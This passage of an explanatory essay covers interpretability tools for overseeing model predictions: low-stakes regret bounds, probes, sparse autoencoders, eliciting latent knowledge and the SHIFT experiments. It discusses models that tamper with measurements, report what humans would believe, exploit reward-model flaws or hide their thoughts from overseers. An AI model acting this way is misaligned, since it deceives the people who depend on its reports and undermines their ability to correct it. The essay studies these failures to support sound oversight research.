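# How mechanistic interpretability could support oversight of predictions from large models

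## Predictions, low stakes and the knowledge inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers read and alter the numbers a network computes, and try to work out what those numbers stand for and how they produce the network's behaviour. One hoped-for use is overseeing the predictions of large models, which people act on in lending, medicine and logistics. Some of these models have picked up regularities that none of their users know about, and people might judge the predictions better if they could read that knowledge. A prediction here is any model output that states what is or will be the case and that someone could in principle score against the truth, so a diagnosis counts as well as a forecast. The overseer is the person who accepts, corrects or rejects the prediction, alone or with AI assistance.

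Suppose a parcel company uses a large model to forecast whether each parcel will arrive late, based on routes, depot records, traffic and weather. The model makes 10,000 forecasts a week, and about 10% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. One reviewer can check 500 before the company acts on them by warning a customer or changing a route. If the reviewer picks forecasts at random, about 50 of the 500 will be wrong. A tool that only chooses which forecasts to check could raise that number to at most 500, or half of the week's errors. The reviewer would still have to recognise those errors, and often will not, because the model has more information than the reviewer does.

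### What makes a setting low-stakes

No single parcel forecast matters much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined this condition precisely in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

Formally, a system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the utility that people can expect if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. (An aligned forecaster is, roughly, one that gives its users its best honest estimate.) The constant ρ is the most that the choice of output at any one step can change U[t], so it caps the harm of one decision. The constant k is the delay before retraining takes effect.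 Developers can train on all data up to step t before the system has to decide at step t + k. The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by no more than O(ρk√T), where the O hides a constant factor that does not grow with T. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for a plan by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, to keep AI research agents honest. The paper treats a setting as low-stakes when ρk, roughly the damage that a system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with the total value at stake.

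A small example shows the effect of the square root. Suppose the hidden constant is 1, one bad decision costs at most $1, and retraining lags by 10 decisions.

| Decisions (T) | Cap on total shortfall (ρk√T) | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $1.00 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0.01 |

The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions. At 100 decisions the cap adds no information, since no decision could cost more than $1 anyway, but by a million decisions it limits the average shortfall to at most a cent.

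Theorists of online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns while in use, call such a shortfall regret. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, define it as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Regret is measured against a benchmark, so it can fall to zero while errors remain. If sudden storms make 8% of parcels impossible to forecast, an aligned model gets those wrong too, and the parcel company cannot reduce the error rate below 8% through training.

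Christiano's cap, taken literally, is of little use to the parcel company. Suppose outcomes and retraining take a week, so that k is 10,000 forecasts. The average shortfall is then at most ρk/√T. This bound drops below ρ only once T exceeds k², or 100 million forecasts, which would take the company about 190 years. Better results exist for a fixed delay of d steps. Qiu and his co-authors attribute a regret of O(√(dT)) to earlier work, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives that rate as optimal. If the hidden constant is again 1, the average shortfall falls to about 14% of ρ after one year of parcel forecasts and about 4% after ten.

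These theorems assume convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads towards the best setting. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano acknowledges this and offers a heuristic argument instead of a proof. He argues that where training fails to find the best network, it should hurt the aligned model about as much as the unaligned one, so the gap between them should still close. This is plausible, and he said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it, but without a proof the bound only suggests what to expect from neural networks and does not guarantee it.

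### What low stakes leave unsolved

The definition excludes rare disasters by assumption. It also makes changing inputs much less harmful. Suppose a strike closes a depot and the parcel model, which has no strikes in its training data, forecasts badly for a fortnight. The company gathers the outcomes and retrains the model, and the errors fall again. Nobody had to foresee the strike, and the company could bear the fortnight's losses. But a fault that spoils every forecast for a week costs 10,000 times as much as one bad forecast, and the setting is low-stakes only if the company can absorb that total.

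The remaining problem is to score outputs well. Christiano argues for this by starting from a run in which an aligned model makes every decision, then swapping in the real model's outputs one at a time. The loss from the swap at step t is U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y*[t] is the aligned model's output. Because U[t] already assumes aligned behaviour at every later step, these losses add up exactly to the total shortfall. A developer who could compute U[t] would therefore only need to train the model on it, one decision at a time, to reduce the total shortfall. The developer would not need a theory of how the model behaves in new situations, because training would cover those situations as they came up.

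Nobody can compute U[t], so an overseer has to estimate it, and what the training produces depends on how good the estimate is. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to average out over many rounds of training, so a reviewer who occasionally marks a good parcel forecast as bad only slows the training down. They worry about systematic mistakes, such as a weakness for claims that exploit human biases. If a reviewer trusts any forecast that mentions the weather, for example, the model will learn to mention the weather whether or not its forecasts become more accurate.

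Christiano thinks that a good objective probably requires something like knowing what the model knows. Here, "knows" refers to internal knowledge, meaning information about the world that a model's activations or weights encode and that the model can use, whether or not its output states it. Suppose the parcel model has learned from a pattern of late scans that a depot is short of drivers, but still forecasts "on time" for a parcel passing through. The reviewer sees nothing wrong on the order page and approves the forecast. If that approval is the training signal, training rewards a false forecast that the model had the information to avoid. A reviewer with the same information about the drivers would have scored it correctly. With parcels, the mistake becomes clear in a few days, when the van does or does not arrive, so some people hold that outcomes alone are enough. When no outcome ever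 becomes available, the reviewer's judgement is the only training signal.

A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He argues that AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people could not understand the pieces.

### Repetition, and when the truth arrives

A setting is repeatable if a model makes the same kind of prediction many times, so that people can measure its error rate and correct it. Parcel forecasts are both repeatable and low-stakes, but a setting can have one property without the other. An AI doctor that reads scans all day works in a repeatable setting, but one missed tumour can kill a patient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) considers such high-stakes decisions, with AI doctors and robotic vehicles among its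 examples. Trial and error alone won't work for them, since any untried action might be disastrous, so the paper proposes letting the system ask a human supervisor for help. Other predictions are low-stakes but not repeatable. If someone asks a chatbot whether a certain hill café will be quiet next Tuesday, little depends on the answer, but nobody will ask that kind of question often enough to learn how far to trust the reply.

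Even in a repeatable setting, people can measure errors only if they learn the truth. They may learn it soon, before the next retraining, or late, after many more predictions have gone out, or never. Researchers who study data streams use much the same division. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null, intermediate and extreme latency, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate, delayed and infinite latency. Most parcel outcomes are known soon. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives two examples of outcomes known late, fraud, which a bank confirms only after a dispute, and loan default, which shows up months after the decision. People never learn what would have happened if a parcel had gone through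 another depot, or the answer to a question that nobody will go back and check.

Late outcomes weaken the regret bound, by an amount that depends on how many predictions they affect. In one bound that Qiu and colleagues cite, regret grows with the square root of (T plus the sum of all the delays). A single parcel that vanishes without trace barely changes that sum. If no outcomes arrive at all, the sum grows like T² and the regret like T, so the bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks. Christiano noted that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. He proposed a weaker target, which asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people can judge now.

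A subtler problem is that the decision itself can determine which outcomes are observed. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Similarly, if a forecast of "late" leads the parcel company to reroute a parcel, nobody finds out whether the first route would have been slow. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* distinguishes this from plain delay. A delay unrelated to the model or the answer only makes the measured error rate out of date, but if the model's decision affects which answers arrive, the measured rate is biased and waiting longer will not correct it.

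A guarantee for audited forecasts extends to the unaudited ones if the audits are chosen at random. When a reviewer checks a random 500 of 10,000 forecasts, the expected regret on all 10,000 is twenty times the regret on the 500. But the reviewer also wants to check forecasts that are likely to be wrong, and a sample chosen that way gives an error rate that is far too high. One compromise is to choose 100 checks at random and use the other 400 on suspicious forecasts. The random 100 would turn up about ten errors and put the overall error rate at 10%, give or take three points. That estimate is crude for one week but quite good after a few months of checks.

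### Reading what a model represents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main list at any layer as a running sum of the numbers the model started with and whatever every layer so far has added. A readout is any tool that turns activations into something an overseer can use, such as a score, a set of labels or a sentence.

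The simplest readout is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. An engineer at the parcel company could save the activations behind last year's forecasts, mark each forecast right or wrong once the parcel had arrived, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is high for the wrong ones, where h is the list of activations. The probe can then score new forecasts with very little computation. A probe that works shows that the information can be extracted from the activations. But it may be tracking something that happens to correlate with the property, and a complicated probe can reach high accuracy with little contribution from the model. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this by Hewitt and Liang, who also train the same probe on random labels and measure the gap between the two accuracies.

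A probe finds only what someone has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations, h, from a few entries in a large dictionary, so that h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and z gives the amount of each entry. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the total size of the numbers in z. The second penalty pushes most of those numbers to zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as h has numbers. People or language models then read the texts on which an entry is most active and guess what feature it stands for. In the parcel model, one feature might be "snow" and another "public holiday".

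A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one that learns by writing descriptions from which a partner network can reconstruct the activations. They consider it more expressive than an SAE, which can only add up items from a fixed vocabulary. But it also makes things up. For a passage about a dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. In its summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for their themes and looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them. It also says the method takes too much computation to run over every token of a long transcript, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe. Generating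 one description for each of the reviewer's 500 parcels would take much less.

On their own, these tools address what a model represents, not how it computes its output. A probe might reveal that the activations encode a shortage of drivers without showing whether the shortage played any part in the forecast. To find out, researchers can subtract the component that the probe relies on from the activations and see whether the forecast changes. A change is evidence that the model was using the information, although the subtraction may have disturbed other things too. No change is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the model may carry the same information somewhere else. More ambitious work traces a circuit, the set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for research that makes causal claims of this sort, which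 excludes a plain probe. An overseer who only wants a warning may not need a causal explanation. A probe that picks out bad forecasts is useful even if nobody knows why it works, at least until conditions change and it stops working without anyone noticing.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a different distinction. Researchers can start with a concept that people already have and look for the part of the network that matches it, as they do with a probe, or they can take the network apart and ask what each part does. Only the second approach offers much hope of describing knowledge that no person had. Such knowledge probably exists. When a model beats every human-designed tool in a scientific field, they point out, that suggests it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. They also cite a small network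 that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers worked out only after the network had learned it. A probe for "this forecast is wrong" does not fit neatly into either approach, because it may draw on knowledge that the reviewer lacks without showing the reviewer what that knowledge is.

### Measuring a score

The parcel company can use a probe's score to rank the week's forecasts from most to least suspect. The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong forecast above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The week's 1,000 wrong and 9,000 right forecasts form 9 million pairs of one wrong and one right forecast, so a score with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks the wrong forecast higher in 6.75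 million of them.

AUROC gives the same weight to every part of the ranking. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbours raises AUROC by the same amount, wherever the pair sits in the ranking. But the reviewer, who can make only 500 checks, cares only about the top. A score that places 500 of the wrong forecasts above everything else and scatters the other 500 at random among the right ones has an AUROC of 0.75, and every check finds an error. A score that puts half of the right forecasts (4,500) at the bottom and shuffles the rest also has an AUROC of 0.75, but the same 500 checks find only about 91 errors.

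## The case for overseers who know what the model knows

A good ranking brings a wrong forecast to the reviewer's attention, but the reviewer may still approve it, as happened with the understaffed depot. Christiano described this problem in 2016 and called it informed oversight. In his view, the overseer needs to know whatever the model knows that is relevant to the output, and interpretability is one way to find this out.

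### Why a careful overseer can reward bad outputs

In training, an overseer scores outputs, and high-scoring outputs become more common. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, describes an agent A that produces an output y and an overseer B that gives it a reward B(y). B wants the reward to reflect the output's real value, U(y). If A cannot predict whether B will overestimate or underestimate that value, then, given everything A knows, the expected reward for each output equals its expected value. A therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the output with the highest expected value.

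A reviewer's approval rewards the wrong predictions when the model has information that predicts the reviewer's errors. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a parcel will arrive on time, and the information in its activations supports 30%. A reviewer who sees nothing unusual thinks 90% is about right. If the reviewer's approval is the training signal, training pushes the forecast towards 90%.

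An overseer who is cleverer than the model may still be unable to judge its output. In one of Arbital's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of the grid. The part is good if some complete solution contains it. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solutions mostly differ from A's, so B cannot tell whether the part is good. A could prove that it is by showing the rest of the grid, but other properties have no such proof. If B wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages in them, A has no short way to prove that a picture is clean. B might do better by watching how A made the picture, but only if B understands something about how A thinks.

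Christiano argues that an overseer who approves only what they can verify gives up the reason for using the model. If the parcel company rejected every forecast its reviewer couldn't justify, it would lose whatever the model had learned that the reviewer didn't know, and a competitor with looser rules would forecast better. Giving the overseer the same data as the model doesn't solve the problem either. In Christiano's example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers, an overseer can observe everything the agent observes and still fail to understand what the agent understands about it.

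The view asks for less than it may seem to. Christiano thinks the overseer needs the facts that the model knows, which is much narrower than a full account of how it works. His example is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to past data. He thinks a regression probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though running one is far easier than choosing the weights by hand. If a regression on old parcels gives two extra hours for every 100 kilometres, the reviewer can read that off and use it without following the algebra that produced it. The example is less comfortable with 5,000 inputs, where a regularity nobody has noticed could be spread over hundreds of weights. (A related proposal, imitative generalisation, would have people learn such facts from the model and then make the predictions themselves.)

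### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how the obvious way to get at a model's knowledge, training it to answer questions, could fail. Its example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people like. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge the footage alone. In some of the futures they approve, a robber has taken the diamond and the camera shows a fake.

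Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. The argument is persuasive when the footage depends on how the robber tampered. It is weaker when tampering leaves the picture unchanged, because a predictor that always predicted an unchanged picture would then be right without representing any robber.

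One proposal for getting the knowledge out is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. People cannot label the hard questions reliably, so the reporter would be trained on easy ones. For instance, a weak AI might run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. The hope is that a reporter that answers these questions honestly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

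Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal state, z, into human terms, giving the answer T(z). For example, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would look up where the diamond is and pick the matching phrase. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage, v, giving the answer H(v). The person is right on every training question, so T(z) and H(v) both match the label. The two reporters therefore have the same training loss, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

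| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A robber took it and faked the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training set can contain correct labels for the first two situations but not the third, because a person labelling the third would write "yes". Including such mislabelled cases would make matters worse, because training would favour the human simulator for copying people's mistakes. If people label 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 98% of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all of them.

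Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find the human simulator or a different reporter, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also considered adding more cameras, but were not satisfied with that approach. Extra cameras may work for a while, but searching for footage that people like also favors ways of getting around the cameras.

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training prefer the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, with a counterexample for each main family of ideas. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage,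 so its answers would vary without being true.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalise sudden flips in the answer during training. Suppose that in a series of robberies, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera, faster each time. Eventually it goes up between two frames and the footage shows nothing odd. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although that robbery was almost the same as the one before. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it very little but reverses its meaning, so an honest translation of such a state would also flip suddenly.

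These counterexamples are thought experiments. They show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, which was the standard the centre had set, but not how often a trained reporter would turn out to be a simulator. That uncertainty is less worrying for a parcel company than for a vault, because the van's eventual arrival provides a label that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

### Telling apart classifiers that agree

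If two models give the same answers wherever people can check, an overseer can still compare how the models reach those answers. Marks calls this cognition-based oversight, which means judging a model by whether it does the intended computation rather than whether its outputs look right. Marks then reduced the idea to a test problem with classifiers, which are simpler than reporters.

Suppose two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, always agree on Dₐ, the ambiguous part of the set D of all inputs that matter. One reaches its answers in the intended way and the other does not. The overseer has to say which will be more accurate on the whole of D, and can look at the activations of both on inputs from Dₐ. In the hard version of the problem, the overseer sees no classification inputs from outside Dₐ, while in the relaxed version the overseer may see such inputs without labels. The two reporters are one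 instance of this problem, in which one classifier labels a statement true when it is true and the other when clever people think it is.

In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), Marks argues that if people can see a fault in a model's outputs, ordinary training usually fixes it with less effort than interpretability would. Interpretability is more promising when people don't know enough to judge the outputs, or can't get the data that would expose the fault. For example, if a pneumonia classifier is trained on positive X-rays from one hospital and negative ones from another, it may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Moving sick patients between hospitals to collect better data would be slow and expensive, but Marks still advises trying to get better data first.

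Marks uses "interpretability" to mean techniques that rely on a person understanding the model's internal computation. A probe that only outputs "this forecast is probably wrong" does not count under this definition, however well it works, because the overseer learns nothing about the reasons.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on a case of the hard version, using a method they call SHIFT (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2025). They trained a classifier on short professional biographies to separate professors from nurses. In the ambiguous training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right by using gender alone. The balanced set, kept for testing, had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

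The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62%.

The researchers then used SAEs to break the model's activations into features and looked for the ones the classifier was using. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on the ambiguous set would change if they set that feature to zero. An exact calculation would require running the model again for every feature, so they used gradients to approximate the effects of many features at once. They applied a cut-off and kept the 67 most influential features. They looked at the texts on which each feature was most active and the words it made more likely, and judged that 55 of the 67 concerned gender and were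 irrelevant to the task. Some were active only on female pronouns.

They set those 55 features to zero, and accuracy on profession rose to 89%. When they also retrained the final layer on the same ambiguous data, accuracy reached 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features made no difference. They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with roughly 30 times as many parameters, where they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. The figures below are percentages on the balanced set, and the worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier classifies least accurately.

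| Accuracy on | Original classifier | Random features removed | Judged features removed | Judged features removed, final layer retrained | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession (Pythia) | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Gender (Pythia) | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Profession, worst group (Pythia) | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Profession (Gemma) | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
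| Gender (Gemma) | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Profession, worst group (Gemma) | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

On Gemma, removing the features removed the gender signal but also damaged the classifier, and most of the gain came from retraining. The retraining data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could still have used gender to predict profession perfectly. It did not return to using gender, which suggests that most of the information it needed to do so was gone.

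This may not have been the hard version of the problem, because the researchers interpreted the features using a large collection of ordinary text, which presumably mentions male nurses. When someone raised this objection, Marks replied that the biographies alone would probably have been enough, since a feature for female pronouns is easy to recognise anywhere. That seems right for pronouns but is less clear for subtler features, and Marks accepted that larger models might cause more serious trouble. The people judging the features had also built the dataset around gender, so they knew what they might find, whereas a reviewer looking for an unknown fault would not.

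### Later attempts to repeat and extend it

The most damaging follow-up, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, appeared by March 2025 and tested how much of the result depended on anything deep in the network. Removing only the ten gender features found right after the model's first step, which turns each token into numbers, gave 85.6% accuracy on profession, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

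The author then dropped the SAEs, deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, and trained a classifier on an early layer, which gave 93.7%. The same deletion gave only 86.5% on the later layer that SHIFT had used. The post concludes that SHIFT may be a good method but that this dataset is too easy to show it. One reply adds that SHIFT may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. But deletion works only if people already know what to delete. SHIFT can reveal a shortcut that nobody had noticed, and that ability is more valuable for oversight.

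Most of the larger follow-ups do not test that ability. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) ran SHIFT on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with a language model judging the features in place of a person. The scores before and after the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter changed the results only modestly. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version that trains a probe to detect the unwanted signal, then removes the features that contribute most to the probe. This requires labels for the shortcut, such as gender, so it measures how neatly an SAE isolates a concept the overseer already knows.

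These tests score a method by how much of the gap it closes:

S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced data − original accuracy)

Putting the original figures into this formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), about 0.86, for Pythia, but only about 0.30 for Gemma before retraining. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind as part of a comparison of more than 200 SAEs. For most designs, the result got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that a large dictionary splits one concept into many narrow features, so removing 20 leaves much of the concept behind. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, mostly improved with size. Their advantage on Gemma-2-2B did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

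Splitting is a practical problem for a human overseer too. A person could read 67 features in an afternoon, but would need a machine to read a concept scattered over thousands. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to do this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers wanted a classifier that would recognise birds without relying on the background, and here too they told the judge which shortcut to look for. GPT-5-mini rated 4,096 components from 1 to 5 for how strongly each related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers switched off everything rated 3 or higher.

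Some extensions go beyond simple classifiers. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller removed selected SAE features from Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotypes about race and gender, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. Marks also reports a related technique for controlling what a language model learns from its training data. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways, but a model trained with this technique learned to write the code while being up to ten times less misaligned than usual. These results suggest that people can often remove a signal once they have found it, but are weaker evidence that people will find a signal they weren't expecting.

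### Predicting what a model will do on new inputs

An overseer who understood a model should be able to predict how it will behave when conditions change. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, since it has two brackets of each kind but the second closing bracket comes too early.

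All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On new strings, most followed one rule or the other. A few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a crude shortcut they had never shown on familiar strings.

The researchers then looked at attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. Each layer has several attention heads. In some models, on familiar strings, one head consistently gave more weight, or less, to positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Single-layer models never had such a head and never learned the nesting rule. The researchers found a similar link in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions, where the possible rules were to move the first auxiliary verb or the main one.

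So a model's internals on familiar inputs can carry information about its behaviour that its outputs on those inputs don't reveal, which is what cognition-based oversight needs. Explaining why was harder. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, some of the models got worse at nesting, as expected, but others got better. In the models that improved, the head that marked them as nesting models had been interfering with nesting. In the English task, disabling the heads that indicated the rule changed almost nothing, so the attention pattern could be a good sign of the rule even where it played no part in carrying it out.

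This also exposes a weakness in SHIFT, which picks features by their influence on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues found that forcing attention to be even lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and that the size of this effect was only weakly related to the effect on new strings (a correlation of 0.24). A component that hardly matters on the ambiguous set may matter a lot later, and SHIFT would leave it off the list. A parcel company would also find it harder to check an interpretation, because it has one large model and cannot yet see how that model will behave next year, whereas the researchers had hundreds of models whose behaviour on new strings they had measured.

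### When "true" looks like "true according to clever people"

Marks has raised the hardest objection to this programme. If someone applied SHIFT to the two reporters, Marks expects that they could mostly find the influential features but would completely fail to decide which ones are unwanted. A human simulator might have a feature for "true according to smart humans", and a direct translator a feature for "true". People interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. Wherever people know the answer, both features are active on the same statements. Where the features differ, a person would already have to know the truth to tell which is which, so judging the features is no easier than judging the outputs.

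In SHIFT the features were easy to read because pronouns are familiar and visible. The depot's shortage of drivers would be harder to recognise, but a reviewer could probably make sense of a feature that was active whenever late scans piled up, and could telephone the depot to check. If the model had learned some regularity with no human name, the reviewer would have a list of parcels on which the feature was active and no idea what they had in common.

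Marks proposes two ways forward. One is to interpret a feature by its role, meaning which other features feed into it and which it feeds into. A feature for what clever people believe should draw on information about people, such as what they have seen or been taught, while a feature for truth mostly should not. It would be a clear warning if the answer itself, and not just its wording, depended on how clever the questioner was. The SHIFT paper gives some reason to think that roles can distinguish mechanisms that outputs do not. Marks and colleagues automatically traced circuits for thousands of small behaviours in Pythia-70M. They found that the model continued a numbered list using both general features for "what comes next" and narrower ones that copied a pattern from earlier in the text. But Marks calls this catalogue slapdash, and leaves open whether knowing all of a feature's circuits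 helps anyone understand it.

The other way is to look for problems where the model's internals are easy to read even though its outputs are hard to judge. Marks's best candidate is measurement tampering, in which a model makes the sensors show a success that never happened. Researchers have already built tests for it. In the SmartVault, a reporter that only says what people would believe has to take the cameras into account in every answer, while an honest one often doesn't need to. It is much easier to check whether an answer depended on the cameras than whether a feature represents truth. The parcel reviewer could similarly check whether a forecast depended on what the order page displays to reviewers.

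Marks points to a 2025 experiment as a proof of concept. Researchers trained a model to have odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to believe that the systems scoring its answers gave these habits higher scores. The habits could have looked unrelated to someone who saw only the model's outputs. Interpretability tools showed that the concept of flaws in the scoring systems was active when the model displayed these habits, and that it affected the model's behavior. Some methods that used only the outputs also worked well.

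A further difficulty is that, on this view, the informed overseer's judgement becomes the training signal, so training discourages any feature the overseer dislikes. Christiano expects that a model trained not to appear to think certain thoughts will learn to hide them, and he does not know whether interpretability will ever be strong enough to withstand such training. He still thinks interpretability is worth having, because even a tool that would fail under that training can give an early warning.

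## The case for people learning from the model and predicting themselves

Christiano's worry about hidden thoughts arises when an overseer has to approve a model's forecasts. Some researchers would rather not act on the forecasts at all. They think people should study the trained network, learn what it has learned about the world, and make the predictions themselves. The parcel company would look inside its model, discover that a run of late scans usually means a depot is short of drivers, and teach its planners to watch for late scans.

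### A microscope instead of a forecaster

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, uses the term "microscope AI" for a network that people inspect to learn what it knows. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long conversations with him. Developers train a network to predict a large body of data, then inspect it with interpretability tools and use what they find to decide what to do. Olah gives the example of Google Translate, which people use for its translations. Interpretability tools would instead give them all the linguistic knowledge that the network has picked up.

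This approach appeals on safety grounds because nobody acts on the network's output. If the parcel model tailored a forecast to win a reviewer's approval, the forecast would do no harm, because no reviewer would read it. A network that had learned a false regularity could still pass it on to people, but they would see it stated and could ask whether it made sense.

OpenAI built something of this kind on a small scale. Olah's team published pictures of what each important neuron in several image-recognition networks responds to. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported that the team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from browsing the pictures.

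Olah himself doubts that microscopes can compete with systems that act directly. He gave Hubinger four ways interpretability could make AI safer and ranked the microscope as the least important. Studying a network takes time, and a rival who just uses its output will move faster. Hubinger suggests that a group with a long lead could take that time without being overtaken. The parcel company's difficulty is more basic, because its planners cannot make 10,000 forecasts a week by hand, however much they have learned.

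### Imitative generalisation and the husky

In 2020 Christiano proposed a scheme in which people supply the judgement and a model copies it at scale. Barnes worked with him to develop a simpler version called imitative generalisation, and explained it with an example about dogs.

Suppose workers who are familiar with dogs but don't know the breeds have to name the breeds in photographs. They have a labelled set of pictures, D, in which every husky is standing on snow, and a new unlabelled set, D′, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. That rule fits D as well as one based on the dog's appearance, but it fails for huskies on grass. People would find the rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky, and the scheme uses that judgment.

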